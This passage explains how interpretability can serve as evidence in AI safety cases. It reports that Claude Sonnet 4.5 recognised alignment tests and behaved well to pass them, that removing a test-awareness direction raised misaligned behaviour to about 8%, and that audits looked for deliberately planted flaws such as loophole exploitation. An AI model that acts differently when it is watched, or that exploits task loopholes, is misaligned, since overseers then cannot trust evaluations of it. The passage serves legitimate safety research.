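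Another commenter asked whether researchers could divide all relevant inputs into regions and explain the model separately in each. This would suit a network whose heuristics change from one kind of input to another. But a claim that failure never occurs would require the regions to cover every allowed input, and an attacker would look for any gaps.

The two camps disagree more about where to put effort than about present evidence. Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and the first commenter wants work on it to continue. The main disagreement is whether partial tools will keep working as models change. Tests on today's models can't settle that, but they can show what such tools contribute now.

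### Interpretability evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Interpretability can support a safety case by testing the other evidence in it. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind, which describes Anthropic's audit as a model for its own approach, says Sonnet had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

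Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model, and more elaborate methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better.

The result is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading. It is weaker evidence that 8% is accurate, because the intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and changing a model's activity can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Both figures also come from a set of tests, so neither measures the rate in ordinary use or on inputs chosen by an attacker.

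A more controlled kind of evidence comes from exercises in which researchers know the right answer. Amodei describes one in which a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Repeating such exercises with many kinds of flaw would give an estimate of how often an audit finds a problem that is there. Suppose auditors find 80% of planted flaws and never raise a false alarm. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a similar flaw, a clean audit lowers this to

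(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

That is a useful reduction, but the calculation assumes that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. A flaw that depends on thousands of weak features may well be harder to find.

Amodei expects such tests to become part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models. He doesn't think governments should mandate the tests yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He would instead have governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
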